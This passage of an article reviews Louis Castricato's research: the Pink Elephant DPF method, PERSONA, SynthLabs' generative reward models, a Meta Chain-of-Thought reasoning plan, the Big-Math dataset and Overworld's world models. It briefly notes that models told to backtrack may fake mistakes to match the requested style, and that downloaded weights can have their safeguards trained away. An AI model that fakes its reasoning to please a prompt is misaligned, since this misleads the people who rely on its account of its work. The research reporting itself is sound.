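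They ended up with 162,000 conversations in 29 domains. Producing these took about 2,000 GPU-hours, but prototyping took roughly 20,000 to 30,000, so a small group could not easily have developed the method from scratch. Castricato wrote the training code and the software for generating the data, and Hailey Schoelkopf trained the models.

The team applied DPO to two sizes of OpenHermes, a fine-tuned version of Meta's Llama 2. They set β to 0.5, which is fairly high, to keep the models' other behaviour much the same. GPT-4 judged whether each response mentioned the forbidden subject. Two of the researchers labelled 200 responses without seeing its verdicts, and agreed with it on 98.5% and 94.5% of them. These are the rates at which each model mentioned the subject:

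| Model | No instruction | Told to avoid the subject |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHermes-7B | 0.33 | 0.36 |
| OpenHermes-7B with DPF | 0.34 | 0.17 |
| OpenHermes-13B | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| OpenHermes-13B with DPF | 0.34 | 0.15 |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| GPT-4 | 0.33 | 0.13 |

The instruction did not help the original OpenHermes models, while DPF cut the rate by about half and hardly changed scores on general benchmarks. The comparison with GPT-4 somewhat favours DPF because the test conversations, though on new subjects, came from the same pipeline as DPF's training data.

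The team also did not compare DPF with full Constitutional AI or with ranked pairs. They tried ILQL but could not get it to converge. The experiment shows that revisions make useful preference pairs, but it does not show that these are better than ranked pairs.

### Who decides what a model should prefer

DPF taught the models to avoid whatever subject the prompt named, so the person deploying the model could choose the subject. Castricato wanted deployers to be able to choose a model's values in the same way. In the interview, he objected to a few "mega labs" defining alignment for everyone, and said he would rather draw on the range of opinion in a community such as EleutherAI.

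His main example was Anthropic's public dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue. He recalled looking through it with someone from EleutherAI and finding nothing that would identify a person as South African but a lot that would identify someone as American. He blamed the prompts, which he believed well-meaning people in San Francisco had written. This is an anecdote, and he said there was no paper on it, just an old Discord message. He had a friend in South Korea who worked on RLHF for Korean, and he said hardly anyone had explored what a good set of principles would be for such communities, except perhaps inside companies such as Samsung and Naver.

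Castricato proposed letting users swap a model's rules in and out. Lambert gave the example of someone who likes all but one of Anthropic's principles but cannot remove that one from a closed model. Open tools now make such changes possible. *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026) used an open model to critique and revise responses under four constitutions, and released the constitutions and the code. The Apertus developers also publish the charter that guides their model. A judge reads each response alongside the charter and writes feedback, and the model learns to respond as if it had seen that feedback.

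Castricato also wanted users to be able to audit every step from their own criteria to the finished model, and he pitched SynthLabs on that basis. But he knew from his own experiments that access to the data isn't enough. He had trained several models on the same preference dataset, removing a different random 10% each time. The models behaved differently, but he struggled to measure the differences, and there was almost no way to tell which examples had caused them.

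Outsiders can answer broader questions if developers publish each stage of training, as the Allen Institute for AI did with Olmo 3. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) compares how Olmo 3's checkpoints make risky choices, and suggests that the chat and reasoning versions diverged mainly during supervised fine-tuning (SFT). According to *Olmo 3* (2025), researchers can also trace the model's reasoning back to its training data.

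### Objections to open alignment

Lambert doubted that open data would be representative, because its contributors are people with access to models and time to spare. He chose between responses for one such project himself because he learned from it as a researcher, but he said "the whole world isn't involved". Castricato agreed. Still, openness at least makes bias easier to find. Castricato could criticise Anthropic's dataset only because Anthropic had published it.

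Finding a bias does not correct it, though, and open projects can also inherit the values built into a large company's model. The Apertus developers' aims include "open values", but they used Alibaba's Qwen models to judge their preference pairs.

Misuse is a harder objection to answer, because anyone who can remove one principle can remove them all. Castricato and colleagues acknowledged that DPF could help censors, but thought it more important that people could make their own choices about moderation, for example to suit their culture. In the interview, Castricato asked who could say that one opinion is better than another "if they're both safe opinions", which leaves open who decides what is safe.

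The Apertus developers require users to accept an acceptable use policy before downloading the model. This lets the developers send users updates, but gives them no control over what users do with the weights. The case for openness is stronger if it treats methods and weights separately. Keeping preference data secret protects little, since anyone who downloads a model can train its safeguards away, so publishing data and methods is easier to defend than publishing the weights of a dangerous model.

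Castricato warned that developers would optimise for any published safety test until it no longer showed whether a model was safe. This concern conflicts with his wish for a process that anyone can audit. As a compromise for chat benchmarks, Lambert suggested keeping a set of prompts secret and publishing new variations on them every week. Safety researchers could similarly open the data and training to everyone while a trusted group keeps the test private.

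### PERSONA: simulating people who disagree

Developers who want a model to suit many kinds of users need to check whether it does, and asking real people again for every new model is slow. For *PERSONA*, Castricato, Lile and colleagues (2024) instead created 1,586 fictional Americans for GPT-4 to play. They took attributes such as age, ancestry and income from Census Bureau survey records and added personality scores, values and mannerisms. GPT-4 filled in details such as lifestyle and rejected about 8.5% of the profiles as inconsistent. One persona is a 73-year-old retired manager from the Philippines, a Democrat who gardens and is low in agreeableness.

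The team took 3,868 contentious questions from PRISM, a dataset of real people's conversations with language models. GPT-4 answered each question without seeing a persona, then critiqued and revised its answer to suit one. This method, again DPF, produced 200 preference pairs per persona, or 317,200 in all. The team said they chose DPF because it tends to outperform Constitutional AI, but they cited the Pink Elephant paper, which had not tested that claim.

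When GPT-4 played the persona, it chose the revision 96% of the time. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the critique prompt described every persona as one that "prefers short answers" and the revision prompt required fewer tokens than the original. A model could probably learn to pick most of the preferred responses by length, without any information about the persona.

In the benchmark, a model answers a question for a persona, and a judge model decides whether the answer needs revision to suit that persona. Models that knew nothing about the persona passed about 5% of the time. Models did best when they first summarised the parts of the profile relevant to the question. With 16 attempts per question, the open model Llama 3 70B beat all the OpenAI models tested.

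To check the role-playing, the team recruited 80 people and assigned four to each of 20 personas. Participants chose the answers their persona would prefer. The team measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. They reported values mostly between 0.6 and 0.8 for GPT-4, but in the same section described its accuracy as relatively low.

The participants were also playing a role, under instructions to ignore their own preferences. The study therefore shows that people and models make similar predictions about what a retired Filipino American would like, and both could be relying on the same stereotypes. A direct test would give a model the profiles of real people and compare its choices with theirs. PERSONA is useful for comparing methods under fixed conditions, but without such a test there is little reason to trust it as a substitute for asking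 people.

It also does little to address Castricato's complaint that preference data is too American, since all the personas live in the United States. Castricato and colleagues acknowledged this limit and warned that models may be worse at playing people from marginalised groups, whose views standard RLHF is most likely to miss.

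## SynthLabs, reward models that reason, and open mathematics data (2024–2026)

Castricato tried to build a business on these ideas with SynthLabs, which launched publicly in February 2024. The company began as a project at EleutherAI, according to *Microsoft, ex-Google CEO back startup that aims to make AI systems work* (Metz, 2024). Castricato became chief technology officer. His co-founders were Nathan Lile, a former chief of staff at Stability AI who became chief executive, and Francis deSouza, who had run the biotechnology company Illumina. Stella Biderman, EleutherAI's executive director, advised them. Microsoft's venture fund M12 and former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt's First Spark Ventures led the first investment round. SynthLabs did not disclose the amount.

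Castricato told Metz that he wanted to democratise access to tools that evaluate and align models automatically. Lile said customers would be able to "decide what alignment means for your business or your personal preferences". In *Why We Invested In Synth Labs*, M12 partners Stewart and Dixit (2024) called the product a "fully auditable, transparent and robust AI alignment platform", using the language of auditing that Castricato had used with Interconnects. Their commercial argument was that human annotators make mistakes, take weeks or months to retune a model, and may see a customer's private data. SynthLabs planned to have AI models give much of the feedback instead. It promised to open-source only some of its software, so how much outsiders could audit would depend partly on what it released.

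### Reward models that write out their reasoning

An AI judge can replace human annotators only if its verdicts agree with theirs. In October 2024, researchers from SynthLabs and Stanford University published a way to train a judge to do this in *Generative Reward Models* (Mahan, Phung et al., 2024). They started with an ordinary language model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Castricato was the sixth of nine authors. The four co-lead authors included Duy Phung, who had trained StableVicuna, and Rafael Rafailov of the DPO paper.

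A conventional reward model takes a response and outputs only a score. The generative version takes a prompt and two responses, writes a comparison, and ends with a verdict, A or B. In one example, a user asks for two animal species that live in the ocean. Response A is "Dolphin and shark", and response B lists sharks, whales and dolphins. Before training, the model chose B, citing its detail. After training, it chose A, writing that B named three species when the user had asked for two.

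Preference data records which response is better but not why, so the team had no explanations to train on. They adapted the Self-Taught Reasoner (STaR), a 2022 method in which a model learns from its own successful reasoning. The judge wrote explanations for response pairs with known answers. In the first version, STaR-SFT, the team fine-tuned the judge only on explanations that led to the right verdict. In the second, STaR-DPO, they made preference pairs from explanations that led to right and wrong verdicts, and trained the judge on them with DPO.

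The first version made little difference. On held-out pairs from UltraFeedback, a general dataset, it was 67.4% accurate, compared with 67.8% for the untrained judge and 73.9% for STaR-DPO. The judge could already write the successful explanations, so imitating them probably taught it little, whereas contrasting them with unsuccessful ones showed it what to avoid.

The team trained one set of judges on UltraFeedback and another on UltraInteract, which covers mathematics, code and logic. They tested both on familiar data, meaning held-out pairs from the same dataset, and on RewardBench, an unfamiliar benchmark. The generative judges gave 32 verdicts on each pair and the majority decided. These are the accuracies in per cent:

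| Judge | UltraFeedback (familiar) | RewardBench, after UltraFeedback | UltraInteract (familiar) | RewardBench reasoning questions, after UltraInteract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, with reasoning | 67.8 | 77.8 | 68.8 | 76.6 |
| Score only | 73–74 | below 78.9 | about 94 | below 50 |
| STaR-DPO | 73.9 | 81.9 | 90.2 | 87.2 |

On familiar data, the score-only model matched or beat STaR-DPO. On unfamiliar reasoning questions it did worse than chance, which suggests that it had learned some surface feature of UltraInteract that predicted the wrong answer elsewhere. STaR-DPO lost only three points on those questions. On RewardBench's other questions, it scored 75.0%, slightly below the untrained judge's 78.0%.

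The team also trained a judge to give its verdict without reasoning first. When trained on UltraFeedback, it scored 78.9% on RewardBench and was about as good as STaR-DPO at chat and reasoning. Most of STaR-DPO's advantage came from safety questions, where it scored 91.0%. When trained on UltraInteract, the judge without reasoning scored only 70.8% on the reasoning questions. Reasoning before the verdict therefore seems to matter most when the test is unlike the training data.

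Training the judge on a stronger model's explanations worked less well than training it on its own. When fine-tuned only on GPT-4's reasoning, the judge scored 62.6% on UltraFeedback and 70.5% on RewardBench, worse than with no training. When GPT-4 supplied only the first round of explanations and the judge wrote the later ones, the scores rose to 71.7% and 78.3%. Small laboratories may therefore not need a closed model as a teacher.

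To use such a judge in PPO, one can compare each new response with a fixed reference response. If *p* is the probability that the judge prefers the new one, the Bradley–Terry formula gives

reward of new response − reward of reference = log(*p* / (1 − *p*))

If 24 of 32 verdicts favour the new response, *p* is 0.75 and the difference is about 1.1. If all 32 do, the formula gives infinity, so a practical system would need a cap.

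Mahan and colleagues measured only how well the judges chose between responses, and left whether a policy could learn to exploit a judge for future work. Majority voting over 32 written verdicts takes far more compute than producing one score, and it added only 1.6 points on UltraFeedback and 3.8 on RewardBench. GPT-4 supplied UltraFeedback's ratings, which weakens the researchers' claim to match human preferences.

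They suggested that generative judges could suit people with conflicting views, because a judge can state the reasons behind a preference. PERSONA addressed the same problem of conflicting views. But the training still treats one verdict per pair as correct, and they did not test the judges on people who disagree with each other.

Later research supports the main finding, with some limits. *GRAM* (2025) also reports that generative reward models generalise better than score-only ones. *LongRM* (2025) finds that generative models often fail when the text they judge is long. *RRC* (2026) uses generative judges to train policies, which Mahan and colleagues did not do. It ranks each response against a set of reference responses, and the policies improved when the judges used more computation and when the set was larger.

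### Training on the search behind a solution

The SynthLabs researchers next applied similar ideas to the model that solves the problem. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, showed that a model could do much better at mathematics by reasoning at length before answering, but OpenAI did not disclose how it had trained o1. *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (Xiang, Snell and colleagues, 2025) offered a theory of what such models do and a plan for building one in the open. Castricato was one of 14 authors, listed in random order, so the paper is not evidence of his personal views on o1.

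They argue that a written solution usually does not show the work that produced it. Their example is the "windmill" problem from the 2011 International Mathematical Olympiad. A line rotates around one of a finite set of points until it touches another point, which becomes the new pivot. Contestants had to show that some starting line would use every point as a pivot infinitely often. The solution is a few sentences long and requires no advanced mathematics, but only a handful of more than 600 contestants found it. It begins with a line that has about half the points on each side, a choice that makes little sense until one has seen the rest of the argument. Most contestants tried standard tools that did not work, and the published solution includes none of these attempts.

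Chain-of-thought, the usual method, has a model write out its steps before the answer. Xiang and colleagues argued that models learn these steps from finished solutions, which works for school algebra because there the steps are also how one finds the answer. For harder problems, they proposed a longer process:

question → exploration, including dead ends → written steps and answer

They called the middle part the Meta Chain-of-Thought and argued that models should learn to produce it. In their plan, developers first run a search program that tries different steps, abandons bad ones and returns to better ones. They write out each search in full as one text and fine-tune a model on many of these texts. Reinforcement learning then rewards the model for correct final answers, so it is free to improve on the searches it was shown.

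The team never ran this plan in full, but they tested some of its premises. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on mathematics problems until it solved about 40% of a test set with one attempt per problem. With 64 attempts per problem, it got at least one correct answer on nearly 85% of them. A reliable way to pick out the correct attempts would therefore let the model solve far more problems.

Another model learned to write up to eight solutions in a row and to choose when to stop. It wrote more solutions for harder problems, averaging 2.45 for the easiest and 5.84 for the hardest. Its accuracy rose by only 2% over the model it started from, and the team partly blamed limited training data for the small gain.

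Prompting models to search, by telling them to check their work and backtrack, did not work either. With these prompts, Llama 3.1 70B's solutions mentioned a mistake about a quarter of the time, compared with under 0.5% normally. Accuracy did not consistently improve, and answers that followed a correction were more likely to be wrong. Xiang and colleagues suspected that models might be faking mistakes to match the style the prompt requested.

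Making the training texts would also be expensive. In the team's sample searches for a single problem, one search could use 20 million tokens, cost about $100 and take half an hour. The team compared these searches with reasoning by o1, an early version of DeepSeek-R1 and a Gemini model on the same problem, and saw similar backtracking and repetition. The similarity is suggestive, but one problem is not enough to show how the companies trained their models.

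The paper's description of what reasoning models do has held up better than its proposed method for training them. Xiang and colleagues thought it unlikely that this kind of reasoning could emerge from reinforcement learning alone in the language models of the time. Later that month, DeepSeek reported that one version of its R1 model, R1-Zero, had learned to re-examine its work and try other approaches through reinforcement learning with automatic checks alone, without fine-tuning on example reasoning. DeepSeek had also tried tree search and models that score individual steps, without much success. Training for the final R1 did start with a few thousand examples of long reasoning, as the SynthLabs plan would suggest, but these were not transcripts of a search program.

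Xiang and colleagues also foresaw that such models might think for too long, since extra attempts raise accuracy and carry no penalty. They proposed multiplying the reward by a number slightly below one for every token of exploration. With a factor of 0.9999, a correct answer earns 0.90 after 1,000 tokens and 0.37 after 10,000.

They blamed slow progress in open research partly on poor software, and described an improvement they had made to GPT-NeoX, EleutherAI's open training framework. trlX had to send new weights over a network to the program that generated responses. In the new design, training and generation share the same GPU memory, so new weights are available immediately. In early tests, it processed 40% more data than a system that copied the weights. However, the shared GPUs have less memory for generation, so separate machines can still be faster when a method generates much more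 text than it trains on.

### Big-Math

Xiang and colleagues considered the lack of open problems with checkable answers an even bigger obstacle than computing power. DeepSeek published R1's weights but not the problems it had used for training. In February 2025, *Big-Math* (Albalak, Phung and colleagues, 2025) released 251,122 problems with checkable answers for training. Castricato was the sixth of its 11 authors, who again came from SynthLabs and Stanford.

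If a problem has a known answer, a short program can compare the model's answer with it and give a reward of one or zero. This removes the learned reward model, along with its errors. But the program checks only the answer, so a lucky guess gets the same reward as sound reasoning. Albalak and colleagues therefore required each problem to have a single correct answer that is hard to guess and can be written as a number or formula. The last condition ruled out proofs, because they had no quick way to check proofs written in ordinary language.

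They began with 643,374 problems from existing open collections and removed near-copies and any that lacked answers or contained links or pictures. Further filters flagged 117,018 multiple-choice questions, 87,984 questions with several parts and 40,509 proofs, with some overlap. Most of these filters combined a search for telltale phrases with a prompt to Llama 3.1 70B. For each model-based filter, they read 100 problems it had flagged and 100 it had passed, added the hard cases to the prompt, and repeated this until the filter caught over 98% of the problems it should have flagged.

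They could not check every answer by hand, so for most sources they had Llama 3.1 8B attempt each problem 64 times and the 405B version five to eight times. They kept a problem only if one of the models reached the listed answer. This removes many wrong answers but also some correct ones to very hard problems, and it can keep a wrong answer if a model makes the same mistake.

To avoid losing so many multiple-choice questions, the researchers had Llama 3.1 405B rewrite them as open-ended questions. One question asked for the sum of the prime factors of 2010 and offered 67, 75, 77, 201 and 210. Llama first noted the topic, the facts to preserve and the form of the answer, a single integer. It then removed the five options and asked for the sum as a whole number. Next it judged whether the new version was still multiple choice or had changed the mathematics, and a last step checked that nothing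 was missing. Since 2010 = 2 × 3 × 5 × 67, the answer is still 77, but a model no longer has a one-in-five chance of guessing it from the options.

Some questions are hard to rewrite this way. One was about which of two products was larger, and its rewritten version required >, < or = as the answer. It failed the judging step because it still offered three choices. A total of 88,983 rewritten questions passed the checks. The researchers then dropped any that neither Llama model could solve or that the smaller one always solved, and 47,010 remained after the other filters.

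Big-Math is more than ten times the size of GSM8k and MATH, the datasets researchers had mostly used, which have about 8,000 and 12,000 problems. It is much smaller than the million problems that Xiang and colleagues had announced a month earlier, but their count included about 600,000 machine-written problems from one source that Big-Math left out. A third of Big-Math also consists of machine-written problems, which are school problems from another dataset, Orca-Math.

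The difficulty ratings may be as useful as the dataset's size. Llama 3.1 8B solved 71,926 of the problems more than 80% of the time and 91,647 less than 20% of the time. A model learns little from problems it always or never solves, so developers can use the ratings to select a range of difficulty that suits their model.

Albalak and colleagues did not report training a model on Big-Math, so the paper does not show how much the filtering helps. They removed exact copies of 1,000 problems from two common test sets, but this would miss reworded copies. Some may well remain, since their filter for similar meaning flagged 7,694 problems from the MATH training set as close to others in the collection.

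SynthLabs put the dataset on Hugging Face and the filtering and rewriting code on GitHub, and the paper includes the prompts. Outsiders can therefore trace how a problem got into the data, which they couldn't do with the Story-Critique Dataset behind CARP. The main steps also used open-weight models, so another group could repeat or change them without permission from a company that keeps its models closed.

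### From language models to playable worlds

By January 2026, Castricato was chief executive of Overworld, formerly Wayfarer Labs, which he co-founded to build world models, which generate a video environment frame by frame as a player moves through it. The company released a preview of Waypoint-1 on 20 January. CGWORLD (2026) reported that the small version ran on home GPUs without an outside server and had an Apache 2.0 licence, which allows commercial use. Castricato said in an online discussion of the release, *Waypoint-1*, that the medium version would have a Creative Commons licence instead. Overworld's *Waypoint-1.5-1B* describes a later model with 1.2 billion parameters, also under Apache 2.0, that runs on gaming cards as old as NVIDIA's RTX 30 series. *Waypoint-1.5-1B-360P* is a version for laptops under the same licence. The company expects world models to advance fastest if, like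 language models, they have open tools that people can run and modify on their own machines. Castricato told GamesBeat, in *Overworld releases AI-based Waypoint 1.5 real-time world simulation system*, that visual fidelity "is not what makes a world feel real", and that people describe the interactions and the environment instead. Running a model locally helps with interaction because the player's commands do not have to travel to a distant server and back.
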